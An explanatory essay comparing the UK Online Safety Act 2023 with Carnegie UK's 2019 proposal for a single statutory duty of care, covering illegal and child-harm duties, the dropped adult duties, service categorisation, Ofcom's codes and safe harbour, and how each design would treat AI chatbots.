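# The Online Safety Act 2023 compared with Carnegie UK's 2019 duty-of-care proposal

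## What Woods and Perrin proposed in 2019

In April 2019, Lorna Woods and William Perrin asked Parliament to put social media companies under a statutory duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take care that an activity does not harm a described group of people. Woods was professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Perrin was a former civil servant who had played a leading part in creating Ofcom, the communications regulator. They proposed a single general duty covering every reasonably foreseeable harm from a service. Their proposal led to the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces and which is the United Kingdom's main law on harm from social media, search engines and other services that carry material from their users. The Act instead has many specific duties, each tied to a kind of content, a kind of user or a category of service.

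Woods and Perrin published their proposal through Carnegie UK Trust, a charity founded by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie in 1913, where Perrin was a trustee. In 2016, after seeing how online abuse affected women in public life, the two had worked with the MP Anna Turley on a bill about malicious communications. By early 2018 they had concluded that regulators were not responding adequately to growing reports of harm, and that neither criminal nor civil law was keeping the problem under control. They first wrote about the scheme in unpaid blog posts, and by April 2019 had gathered it into one document, *Online harm reduction*.

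Woods and Perrin proposed regulating how a social network is designed and run, rather than its decisions on single posts. Lawyers call this systemic regulation. Much of the debate about social media law at the time was about whether a platform is a publisher, answerable for each post, or a mere carrier with immunity. Woods and Perrin thought this debate unproductive, because rules about individual items of content are so hard to apply at the scale of a large network. They compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, which a company owns and the public uses. What happens on the network depends on the company's decisions about its terms of service, its software and the resources it puts into enforcing the terms and maintaining the software. They drew on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who described computer code as the architecture of cyberspace, permitting some conduct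 and ruling out other conduct. They reasoned that if harm follows from a company's choices, the company should answer for the foreseeable risks and bear the cost, as a polluter does.

### A duty borrowed from workplace law

The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence, the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the damage, and that the damage was foreseeable. Someone harmed through social media would struggle to show several of these things, because courts rarely hold a defendant liable for what a third party did and have been reluctant to compensate mental suffering short of a recognised psychiatric illness.

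In negligence, a person is still generally liable for making matters worse, but only exceptionally for failing to protect someone from injury. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police had cleared up after a crash on black ice, taken away their warning sign and left. About twenty minutes later another car skidded on the same ice, and two drivers died. The court rejected a claim by one driver's widow. Under the same rule, a company that merely fails to stop one user abusing another would often escape liability. Woods and Perrin regard the company's own design as part of the cause, but a victim suing in negligence would have to persuade a court of that.

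A statute can settle in advance who owes the duty, to whom, and for which harms. If a regulator enforces the duty, nobody has to prove that a particular feature injured a particular person. Woods and Perrin modelled their proposal on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure "the health, safety and welfare at work" of employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The section lists some matters that the duty includes, such as safe machinery and training, but doesn't limit the duty to them. Employers assess their own risks and choose their own precautions.

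*ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guide for inspectors who enforce the 1974 Act, traces the settled meaning of "reasonably practicable" to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the law can require a precaution whose costs exceed its benefits. In the Executive's example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Some accidents will still happen even when an employer has done everything the law requires.

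Woods and Perrin carried this wording over almost intact. The first part of their draft duty would require an operator to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that users were "free from harm arising from its operation or use". The second would require the operator to run its business so that people who did not use the service, but whom it might affect, were "not appreciably harmed". It adapts section 3(1) of the 1974 Act, which protects people other than employees, and the word "appreciably" makes the protection weaker than the one users get. Woods and Perrin added this second part after the 2018 version. They had in mind a woman whose intimate pictures someone posts on a site she has never joined.

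### Which harms

Parliament would list the main kinds of harm without ruling out others. Woods and Perrin's list included threats and hate crime (to which they wanted to add misogyny), economic harm, harm to national security, emotional harm, harm to young people, and harm to justice and democracy. The regulator would fill in the detail and update it, and each company would also have to look for unlisted harms that it could foresee on its own service. They thought criminal law could not determine which harms were covered, because much serious harm breaks no criminal law and some of it comes from the design of a service rather than from users' posts.

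Woods and Perrin's list of harms included economic harm, which covered fraud, counterfeit goods and ticket touting. They cited a parliamentary committee's estimate that online fraud cost £10 billion, with only about a fifth of all fraud reported to the police. They deliberately included emotional harm less severe than the psychiatric injury that courts require in negligence. Their examples were the abuse of one person by many others and services designed to be addictive, and they noted that the criminal law on stalking and coercive control had already moved in this direction. Harm to democracy differed from the other harms because it falls on society at large, and it included the intimidation of people in politics, disinformation, and interference with trials.

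An obvious objection is that "harm" is too vague a word to justify large fines. Woods and Perrin answered by citing Baroness Grender's remark in the House of Lords that Ofcom had been protecting television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material" since 2003 without anyone complaining that the words were meaningless. The comparison is of limited help because a broadcaster chooses its programmes, whereas a platform carries the speech of millions of strangers, and Woods and Perrin themselves said that the broadcasting model would not scale. *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), which they wrote with Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, gave a better answer two months later. An employer who sees a floorboard sticking up fixes it without first asking whether it will break a leg or twist an ankle. On this view, a company needs to spot the feature that creates a risk of relevant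 harm but does not need to define the eventual injury exactly.

Harm was also difficult to prove. Much of the research showed a correlation between social media use and harm without showing causation, and long controlled trials are hardly possible on software that changes more than once a day. Woods and Perrin therefore turned to the precautionary principle, in a version that a group of British government risk specialists published in 2002. Under this version, regulators should act on the best advice they have when there is good reason to believe that something may harm people and scientists cannot settle the matter in the time available. The principle lets a risky activity continue under supervision, and Woods and Perrin recommended it to companies as protection against politicians who wanted bans. It would guide the regulator in deciding what to treat as harmful, but a company's obligations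 would still depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable.

### Which services

A service would qualify if it had a strong element of two-way or many-way communication, showed user-generated content to the public or a large group, and was not already subject to a detailed content regime like those for broadcasting and the press. Woods and Perrin originally meant to regulate only services with more than about a million UK users, but they dropped the threshold in their January update, *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019). People they consulted had told them that terrible things can happen to children on small networks. Woods and Perrin also noted that design mistakes made while a company is growing cause trouble later, and that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. They answered the concern that this would crush start-ups by saying that size and resources would count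 in judging what was reasonable, so a small firm could concentrate on the obvious high risks.

Woods and Perrin thought the behaviour a service tolerated should depend on its context. A service open to both children and adults should have a very low tolerance for harmful behaviour, whereas a forum for football fans, with rules its members had agreed, might allow robust or even aggressive talk within the law. The duty would cover messaging services that allowed large or public groups, but not one-to-one messages, which they treated as private correspondence. They did not decide whether to include search engines, saying they had not had time to consider the question fully. Search engines, like social networks, show people content selected through corporate decisions, and journalists had recently reported that Bing returned images of child abuse that Google did not. But searchers do not interact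 with one another, and a duty of care might be the wrong tool for questions about impartiality and access to information.

### The harm reduction cycle

The duty would have worked through a repeated cycle, which Woods and Perrin compared to pollution control. The regulator would draw up a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harm, and consult the public and the companies on it. Each company would then survey its own service, adapting the template as needed, and publish the results as a baseline. It would count what Woods and Perrin called artefacts: types of content, ways a recommendation algorithm behaves, and anything else that was likely to cause harm under the regulator's code or that the company could foresee causing harm. Woods and Perrin considered statistical samples and complaint logs sufficient, and said that neither Parliament nor the regulator should demand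 constant monitoring of users.

Next the company publishes an action plan setting out what it has changed, what it will change, how long that should take, and how far it expects each harm to fall. Users, victims and charities comment, and the regulator says whether the plan looks sufficient. Once the changes have had time to work, the company measures again. If harm has risen or stayed level, it must write a new plan, and the regulator may decide that the company is in breach of its duty. If harm has fallen, the next plan builds on what worked. The next round also covers any new kinds of harm found in the survey. Industry would largely write the codes of practice, based on this experience, for the regulator to endorse.

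The cycle's main attraction is that companies are judged by results. However, counting artefacts is a better measure of how much risky material or design people encounter than of how many are harmed by it, so a good score is only as reliable as the code's definition of what is harmful. Companies would also be measuring themselves, which is one reason Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator to have strong powers to demand information.

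### The regulator and its powers

Woods and Perrin said the regulator must be independent of ministers and industry. They considered the bodies responsible for advertising, film classification, data protection and workplace safety, but preferred Ofcom for its experience with online industries and multinational companies. Creating a new regulator would have been slow. Ofcom itself had taken three years to go from white paper to opening, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices. The regulator's sanctions would include enforcement notices, orders to display a company's offence prominently to users, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

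Woods and Perrin were warier of stronger sanctions. Blocking a whole platform because of harm on one part of it silences everyone else there, and the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned "collateral censorship" of that kind. Directors can be imprisoned under the 1974 Act, where 7% of cases ending in conviction bring a custodial sentence, but they doubted that prison was appropriate where free speech was at stake. They accepted that the duty itself could interfere with freedom of expression, but defended it as proportionate because it targeted no type of speech and a company could often comply through age checks or better reporting tools without removing anything.

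Individuals would have no right to sue for breach of the duty, though they would keep existing claims such as defamation. Few people could afford to sue the companies, and a stream of private claims would complicate a regime aimed at systems. In case the regulator was slow or overlooked a problem, approved advocacy groups could bring a "super-complaint" about features of a service that cause harm.

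Woods and Perrin had guessed that about thirty clauses would be enough to legislate for their proposals. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, which they wrote with Walsh in December 2019, had about sixty, in twenty sections. They kept it that short by amending the existing Communications Act wherever they could. Section 2 contains the two-limbed duty and a non-exclusive list of harms. Ofcom would have to issue codes on general matters such as risk assessment and service design, with only two on particular content, child sexual exploitation and national security. Following a code would count in a company's favour when Ofcom set a penalty, but other measures might serve equally well or be necessary. Designated bodies would get a reasoned reply to a super-complaint within 90 days. The Bill went further than the April paper on blocking, since it let Ofcom order internet providers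 to cut off an operator whose breach risked serious harm and which was not complying with an enforcement notice in time.

### From White Paper to Act

The government's Online Harms White Paper, published on 8 April 2019, included a statutory duty of care, which Woods and Perrin welcomed the same day in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). By June, Woods and colleagues were objecting that the government had organised its proposed codes around eleven types of content. The government responded to the consultation in December 2020, according to *Online Safety Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. It published a draft Bill in May 2021, and a joint committee of MPs and peers reported on the draft that December. Ministers introduced the Bill on 17 March 2022, and the Commons gave it a second reading on 19 April, according to the table of debates annexed to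 the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023). Some clauses went back to committee in December 2022. The Lords considered the Bill from 18 January to 6 September 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023). On 19 September, the day of its last parliamentary stage, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) counted six years and eight Secretaries of State since the first Green Paper in *It's (nearly) here*. The Bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. The same day, Davidson (2023) announced in *Online safety and Carnegie UK* that the charity was ending its programme and that Woods and Walsh would carry on through a new body, the Online Safety Act Network.

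## One general duty or many specific ones

The *Online Safety Act 2023* keeps the phrase "duty of care", but in the plural. Part 3 imposes "duties of care" on companies that run search engines or user-to-user services, the Act's term for services on which people can encounter content that other users post or share. None is a general duty to protect users from foreseeable harm. A company's duties depend on the kind of service it runs, whether children are likely to use that service and whether Ofcom has put it in a category that carries extra duties.

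Section 1 comes closest to a general duty. It states that the Act's purpose is to make regulated services safer for people in the United Kingdom, and that the companies' duties "seek to secure" that services are "safe by design", with a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. Ministers added the section after pressure from several parties. Lord Parkinson, who took the Bill through the Lords, said in July 2023 that it summarised the Bill accurately and introduced no new concepts. Woods, in *Safety by Design*, an explainer for the Online Safety Act Network, accepts that the section does not widen the duties, but treats it as a benchmark for how well a company performs them. On that reading, a company that does nothing about design until after harm occurs is performing its duties badly. But section 1 does not apply to harm from a company's design that no specific duty covers.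 The Act never defines "safe by design", and Woods thinks "safe" probably refers only to the problems that the Act identifies.

### Illegal content

Every regulated user-to-user service owes the duties on illegal content. Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is illegal if publishing, possessing or viewing it amounts to a relevant offence. The stronger duties apply to priority offences, which cover terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and a further list that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, includes drugs, firearms, sexual images and fraud. Other offences count if the victim is an individual, with exceptions for matters such as intellectual property and the quality of goods.

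A company starts by assessing its own risks. Section 9 requires the assessment to be "suitable and sufficient", and the company must carry out another before any significant change to the service. For each kind of priority illegal content, it judges how likely users are to encounter it, given the service's algorithms and how fast and widely posts can spread. It must also identify the features that carry the most risk and consider the effect of its business model.

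Section 10 then requires the company to take proportionate measures in the design or operation of the service. These must aim to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and to manage both the risk of criminals using the service for priority offences and the risks of harm that the assessment found. The company must also minimise the time that priority illegal content stays on the service, and swiftly remove any illegal content it learns about.

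Most of this is the kind of systemic regulation that Woods and Perrin wanted. Where proportionate, the measures must cover algorithms, staff policies and user support as well as moderation. But these duties require a company to examine its design only for how it relates to crime.

### Content harmful to children

Services that children are likely to access have further duties about legal content. Sections 60 to 62 divide this content into three classes. Section 12(3) sets a strict standard for primary priority content and a lower one for the other two classes. Section 13(2) narrows the duty further for non-designated content.

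| Class | Content | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography; content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
| Priority | Bullying; abuse or incitement to hatred over characteristics such as race, sex or disability; encouragement or graphic depiction of serious violence; dangerous stunts; harmful substances | Protect the age groups at risk from encountering it |
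| Non-designated | Any other kind presenting "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" | Protect the age groups at risk, but only from kinds that the company's own risk assessment has identified |

For primary priority content, a company must use age checks that are "highly effective", unless it bans that kind of content for everybody. Section 12(2) adds a broader duty to manage the risks of harm that the company found in its section 11 assessment. That assessment must consider different age groups separately. It must also cover features that let adults contact children or that affect how much children use the service, such as videos that play automatically. Woods and Perrin named addictive design as a harm in 2019, and the Act at least makes companies examine it for children.

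The non-designated class also preserves part of the 2019 proposal, because companies must look for harmful content that Parliament did not list. If they find any, they must tell Ofcom what kind it is and how common it is. The law firm Bristows gives two potential examples from Ofcom, "body image content" and "depressive content".

### What happened to the adult duties

The government had also planned duties on legal content harmful to adults. Under the draft Bill of May 2021, the largest platforms (Category 1 services) would have had to assess the risk from such content and state in their terms of service how they would deal with it. Woods, Perrin and Walsh thought this duty ill-defined and weak, pointing out in Carnegie UK Trust's *The Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) that a company can "deal with" a problem by deciding to do nothing. The children's duty, by contrast, required companies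 to mitigate and effectively manage the risks.

Opponents of the adult duties feared that platforms would remove lawful speech as a precaution, even if the clause did not require it. In November 2022 the Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would drop the duties, and the clauses were removed when the Bill returned to committee in December.

Section 15 of the Act gives adults more control over what they see. Category 1 services must offer features that reduce a user's chance of encountering certain content, or that warn the user about it. This covers content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, and content that abuses people or incites hatred against them over race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. Services must give each registered adult an early chance to choose a setting, and must also let adults filter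 out users who have not verified their identity. Services must first assess how likely adults are to encounter the content, but sections 14 and 15 do not require them to assess how much harm it does.

These tools leave much of the work of staying safe to the user. Woods draws on the principles of privacy by design to argue that user tools alone would not amount to a "by design" approach. The Act also has duties about terms of service, but these hold large platforms to rules they choose themselves.

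The removal of the adult duties left most of what Woods and Perrin had called emotional harm outside the Act when the victim is an adult and nobody commits a crime. This includes lawful misogyny and the abuse of one person by a crowd, although adults on large platforms may be able to filter some of it. The draft Bill had already left out some of the other harms on the 2019 list. Carnegie UK Trust complained in 2021 that the draft omitted harm to democracy, disinformation that damages society, and financial fraud except where users posted it.

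Parliament later narrowed the gap on fraud. The contents list in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) includes separate duties on fraudulent advertising in sections 38 and 39. It also includes an advisory committee on disinformation, a much weaker response than a duty on companies. The illegal content duties cover disinformation only when it amounts to an offence, such as the false communications offence in section 179. Counterfeit goods, which Woods and Perrin had included under economic harm, largely fall within the exception for intellectual property.

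### The 2021 case for a general duty

Woods, Perrin and Walsh proposed keeping the specific duties and putting a general duty above them as a backstop. The specific duties would add different obligations for different threats. In their view, types of content are essentially proxies for types of risk.

They first pointed out that the draft Bill's duties on legal content applied only to content harmful enough to meet a definition, yet a service can do serious harm with posts that all fall short of it. One post about self-harm may do little damage, but a platform that keeps sending such posts to the same person may do a great deal. In their other example, a Twitter user criticised Yorkshire Tea because its teabags had appeared in a photograph with the politician Rishi Sunak. The company's reply was so popular, and so many people tagged the critic when they shared it, that messages temporarily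 flooded the critic's account, though no single message need have been harmful. The draft Bill did not make clear whether a company should judge harm post by post or consider the posts' combined effect.

Parliament answered much of this in the definition of harm. Section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* includes harm from the way content spreads and cumulative harm, which can arise when somebody repeatedly encounters one kind of content or several kinds in combination. The section expressly lists algorithms as a cause of cumulative harm. But the definition has effect only through the duties that use it. Under section 13(4), the duty to keep children from encountering content applies only where the danger lies in the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination", although the duty to manage risks to children has no such limit. For adults, the wider definition helps only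 with illegal content and the use of a service for crime.

The three also objected to the draft Bill's standard of effort. The 2019 proposal and the 1974 workplace Act require reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whereas the draft Bill required "proportionate" steps without making clear what they should be proportionate to. It also did not require a company to be reasonable in deciding whether a risk existed. Carnegie UK Trust worried that companies would avoid examining the problematic parts of their services, which would weaken every duty that depended on the risk assessment.

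The final Act guards against careless risk assessments better than it defines "proportionate". A company that ignores an obvious danger will struggle to show that its assessment is "suitable and sufficient". The Act names two factors as particularly relevant to proportionality, the findings of the risk assessment and the company's size and capacity, but does not explain how to weigh them. Sections 10 and 13 also lack the presumption in favour of safety found in workplace law, which excuses an employer from taking a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

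Finally, Woods, Perrin and Walsh argued that rules built around content would leave gaps, and that more would open as technology and people's habits changed. One existing gap concerned services that lead users to worse material on other platforms. The draft Bill's risk assessment covered illegal content that people encountered "by means of" a service, and it was unclear whether this included content on those other platforms. Section 9 of the Act keeps the same wording. However, the Act also requires companies to assess whether their services facilitate priority offences, which may cover some of these cases.

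Section 219 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets ministers make regulations adding to the listed kinds of content harmful to children. Ofcom must review such content at least every three years and advise on changes. Under the non-designated class, a company can deal with a new kind of harmful content without waiting for ministers. There is no equivalent class for adults, so covering a new harm to them that breaks no criminal law would generally require a new offence or an amendment to the Act.

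### One feed under both designs

Suppose a recommender system detects that a user lingers on sad posts and begins showing them dozens of posts a day about self-harm. Each is mild, perhaps a few lines of verse or a photograph of a healed scar. None encourages self-injury or explains how to do it.

Under the 2019 proposal, the company would owe the user a duty whether they were 14 or 34. Woods and Perrin included self-harm under emotional harm, and wanted companies to act before distress became a recognised psychiatric injury. If the company could foresee the harm, it would have to take reasonable steps, such as limiting how often the feed shows posts about self-harm. How much it had to do would depend on the user's age and on the setting, since members of an adult support forum may have come there specifically to read about self-harm.

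The Act reaches a similar result for the child, but in more steps. These posts do not encourage, promote or give instructions for self-injury, so they are not primary priority content, and they match nothing on the priority list. They could still be non-designated content if posts of this kind present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The company would have to assess that risk, and section 234 lets it count the effect of repetition. Ofcom's example of "depressive content" also supports this reading.

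If the company's risk assessment identifies the problem, section 12(2) requires proportionate measures, which can include changes to the algorithm. The company could argue that it need not keep the posts away from children altogether, since the danger comes from repetition, but it would still have to manage the risk. If its assessment misses the problem, the duty to protect children from this kind of content does not arise, and Ofcom would have to show that the assessment was inadequate.

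The Act requires services to do almost nothing for the adult. The posts are legal, so the illegal content duties do not apply, however many posts the system sends. The control features in section 15 do not apply either, because they cover only content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-injury. Even if the posts did qualify, only a Category 1 service would have to offer the features, and the adult would have to choose to use them. The Act therefore largely solves the problem in Woods, Perrin and Walsh's 2021 example for children, but not for adults.

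### Can people foresee what the law requires?

A general duty would cover the adult, but it would also make the law harder to predict. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, an article on his internet law blog, Graham Smith (2026) argues that anyone subject to regulation should be able to tell in advance, with reasonable certainty, how to comply. He bases this on the rule of law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Uncertainty also affects users, because the steps platforms take to meet their duties can interfere with freedom of expression. Users cannot predict which of their lawful posts a platform will restrict if it is unsure what the law requires. Smith is writing about the existing Act, but his argument has more force against a duty covering every foreseeable harm.

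In 2019, Woods and Perrin proposed that Parliament should name the main harms and the regulator should define them in codes. They noted that regulators already worked from broad wording. European rules required video-sharing platforms to protect children from material that might impair their "physical, mental or moral development", and let national regulators interpret the phrase. The Information Commissioner was writing a detailed children's design code from general instructions.

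This meets part of the objection, since Smith accepts that the necessary clarity can come from Ofcom's implementation as well as from the statute. However, the 2019 duty also covered harms that a company could foresee but no code mentioned. This would let the duty keep up with change, but companies would have the least guidance on these harms. The uncertainty matters less to users when the remedy is a design change, because a platform can stop its recommender from repeatedly showing posts on one subject without deleting anyone's posts. The Act also leaves some uncertainty, as companies have to decide for themselves what counts as an "appreciable number" of children.

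### The test of AI chatbots

Woods and Perrin described a statutory duty of care as "largely future-proof". AI chatbots are a good test of that claim because they reached a mass public only in late 2022. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. When a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm in a private conversation, there is no other user. Section 55 treats some bots as users, but not those controlled by the service's provider. If people can share their conversations with one another on the service, it becomes a user-to-user service, but the duties then concern what users share. A chatbot that searches the web may separately count as a search service.

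The 2019 proposal would have missed the private chatbot too. It applied to services that displayed user-generated content to the public or a large group, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not displayed to either. The regulator would have written detailed criteria and kept the list of services up to date, but it would have had to base both on those characteristics. A general duty can extend to new harms on the services within its scope, but someone still has to define that scope.

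The two designs would treat a chatbot that a social network builds into its own service differently. The 2019 proposal would clearly have applied to the network, whose duty would have covered harm arising from the operation of the service, including the chatbot's replies. Under the Act as Parliament passed it, the duties on illegal content and content harmful to children extend only to user-generated content, so they would not ordinarily cover a private reply from the network's own chatbot.

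Parliament has since added powers to bring AI-generated illegal content within the Act through secondary legislation, according to Smith. He considers the Act's foundations defective and doubts that such amendments can fix it. He fears that the law will keep swinging between flexibility and prescription, and between leaving decisions to the regulator and taking them back into legislation. Adopting the duty proposed in 2019 would not obviously end that cycle, because it would make the law more flexible and leave more decisions to Ofcom.

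## Which services are covered, and how compliance is judged

The Act covers more kinds of service than Woods and Perrin proposed in 2019. They excluded one-to-one messages and had not decided whether to include search engines, whereas the Act applies to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and gives search engines their own duties. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, also lists forums, message boards and dating apps among the services covered. A service must have links to the United Kingdom but, as in the 2019 proposal, needs no minimum number of users. The Act covers more than 100,000 companies, according to *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*, an article in the compliance trade publication GRC Report.

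### Extra duties for large services

The Act places further duties on categorised services. Section 95 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to keep a three-part register of these services. Ministers set the thresholds in regulations in 2025, and Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026. The figures below come from Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* and refer to average monthly active users in the UK. A content recommender system is software that selects or ranks the posts each user sees.

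| Category | Threshold | Services listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million users and a content recommender system; or more than 7 million users, a recommender system and a way to forward or share posts | 11, including Facebook, TikTok, WhatsApp, Reddit and Roblox |
| 2A | A search engine with more than 7 million users, with an exception for some that search only selected sites on one subject | 4, including Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT Search |
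| 2B | More than 3 million users and direct messaging between them | 24, including Discord, Airbnb, Mumsnet and Pornhub |

ChatGPT appears only because it can search the web. The extra duties apply to its search function and results, and Ofcom made no finding that they extend to the rest of the chatbot.

No service can enter any of the three categories without a large number of users. Under Schedule 11, the Secretary of State sets the thresholds after advice from Ofcom (UK Government impact assessment, 2024). For Category 1, ministers had to consider how easily, quickly and widely posts spread. For 2A and 2B they had to consider the risk of harm, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), but the thresholds they chose still depend on user numbers. Ofcom therefore cannot register a forum with 50,000 members, however dangerous it is. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online,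 objected in *Holes not fixed* that high-risk services would escape the Act's most stringent duties.

Ofcom answers that small services still owe the duties on illegal content and, where relevant, on content harmful to children, and that it can take enforcement action against them. This deals with much of the objection, because many Category 1 duties, such as the duty to enforce a service's own terms, would do little good on a forum that exists for a harmful purpose. The gap is more serious for adults who come across lawful hateful or self-harm content on a small service, which does not have to offer them the filters in section 15. Under the 2019 proposal, a small company might have had less to do, but no harm would have fallen outside its duty because of its size.

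The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, objected to the thresholds for the opposite reason and challenged the regulations in court. The case ended in August 2025 with the thresholds still in place. It also delayed the register, which Ofcom had planned to publish that summer, according to *OSA categorisation*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Ofcom put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" services rather than in Category 1. These services have at least 75% of the required users and meet at least one of the conditions on functions, but they owe no extra duties.

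Registration has so far brought only some of the extra duties into effect. Duties to protect freedom of expression and privacy applied from 10 July 2026, but those on fraudulent advertising and user controls will not apply until codes of practice are in place. Ofcom's consultations on these codes closed on 2 October, and it has promised final versions by mid-2027. Three years after Royal Assent, no company yet has to give adults the section 15 controls. Companies can appeal against registration to the Upper Tribunal within a month, and an appeal suspends the relevant duties until the tribunal decides.

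### How a service complies

Compliance starts with evidence Ofcom gathered. Its registers of risks describe how harms arise online, and its risk profiles show companies which features and types of service can be particularly risky, as Ofcom's *Volume 1* explains for the children's duties. Each company then assesses its service and rates the risk of each kind of harm as high, medium or low.

Next the company consults the codes of practice, where its risk ratings and size determine which measures apply. Ofcom explains its reasoning in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, a chapter published with the first illegal content codes. Even a small service should take the grooming measures if its risk of grooming is high. A very large service should take some demanding measures even if its risks are low, because of its resources and reach. After putting the measures in place, the company monitors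 and reviews their effect.

The measures vary in how much discretion they give companies. Some are specific, such as hash matching, in which software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Others define a result but leave the method to the company. For example, a search engine that knows of illegal content should remove it from its results or rank it lower. Others are more general, such as setting performance targets and tracking new kinds of illegal harm.

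Section 49(1) adds the safe harbour by requiring Ofcom to treat a company that takes all the applicable measures in a code as complying with the duties the code covers. For the illegal content codes, these are the safety duties and the duties on reporting and complaints. The duty to assess risk is separate, so a company that follows a code can still breach that duty by assessing risk poorly. A company may choose measures other than those in a code, but it must record how they satisfy the relevant duty and consider their effect on freedom of expression and privacy. In a memorandum on the codes, the UK Government adds that such companies must be able to "demonstrate equivalent effectiveness".

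Companies can rely on a safe harbour only if they can tell whether they qualify for it. Schedule 4 therefore requires Ofcom to have regard to the principle that code measures should be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what to do in practice. Measures must also be proportionate to the risk that Ofcom finds in services of each kind and size. But the same schedule sets much broader objectives for the codes, which Ofcom has to pursue through precise instructions. One is that companies should design and operate their services, including their algorithms, to protect users from harm.

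### The checklist objection

In February 2024 the Online Safety Act Network, in its *Full response to Ofcom’s consultation on protecting people from illegal harms online*, accused Ofcom of a "rules-based, tick-box approach". Ofcom was adding a measure to the draft codes only when it had enough evidence for that measure, so it could document a risk in its own research that the codes did nothing to address. A company might find the same risk in its assessment, do nothing about it and remain in the safe harbour. The Network quoted an Ofcom official who had told a webinar that some voluntary principles would go further than the codes "for quite a while", because code measures needed stronger evidence. The precautionary principle in the 2019 proposal would have let the regulator act sooner.

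The Network proposed one additional measure as a remedy, for platforms of every size. Each platform would need a system for identifying appropriate ways to address the risks its assessment had found in the service's design and functions. What was appropriate would depend on the size and type of service, best practice and the state of the art. The measure would have put something close to the 2019 general duty into the codes, although in these codes it would have covered only illegal content.

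Ofcom did not adopt the measure. When the final codes appeared, 5Rights complained that most of the measures were content moderation and reporting tools, which do little to prevent harm. It also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which companies already doing more than the codes recommend could cut back without losing the safe harbour. Airbnb told Ofcom that if the codes were too prescriptive, companies might follow them to be sure of complying instead of investing in something more effective.

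Ofcom replied that Parliament had created the safe harbour and that Ofcom had no discretion to remove it. A measure that made companies remove all risks would go beyond the Act, which requires only proportionate steps. Adding "where proportionate" would not help, since companies would not know how to qualify for the safe harbour. Ofcom also has to assess the impact of each measure, and said it could not do this without knowing what compliance would involve. It did strengthen the governance measures, so that companies should have reporting and audit processes for managing their risks, including any that remain after they follow the codes.

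Ofcom is right that it cannot rewrite section 49. Its argument about clarity is less convincing, because the Network had asked for a system for choosing measures, not the removal of every risk, and the codes already contain some general measures. Even so, under that system a company would have gained legal protection by making choices that Ofcom could judge only afterwards, and a safe harbour is meant to avoid that kind of uncertainty. The governance changes are a partial answer because they make it harder for managers to overlook a remaining risk, but they do not require managers to reduce it.

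Ofcom has since lengthened the list. In May 2026 it decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, and in June it decided to recommend crisis protocols, which are plans for handling a surge of illegal or harmful content during a serious threat to public safety. The crisis measures came into force on 2 November, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith.

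A larger package of measures followed in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, though it still has to go through Parliament. Certain services should use technology that detects previously unidentified child abuse images, ban users who share such material, and use hash matching against terrorism content. They should also act to remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Critics wanted design measures like this change to feeds, but the decisions Ofcom highlights are again separate instructions for particular problems. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using detection technology against a wider range of harms.

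### A service stuck at 8%

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the safe harbour. A service has 5 million UK users, and a survey finds that 8% of them, or 400,000 people, came across illegal threats in the past month. The company has assessed its risks properly and takes every applicable code measure, but a year later the figure is still 8%.

Under the 2019 harm reduction cycle, the company would have published the 8% as a baseline, along with a forecast of, say, 5%. Since the figure had not fallen, it would have to write a new plan with different measures, perhaps limiting messages from strangers. The regulator could also decide that the company was in breach, but this would not be automatic. The company would have to explain the result, and might show that threats had increased across the internet and that its measures had kept the figure from reaching 12%, or that the remaining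 precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

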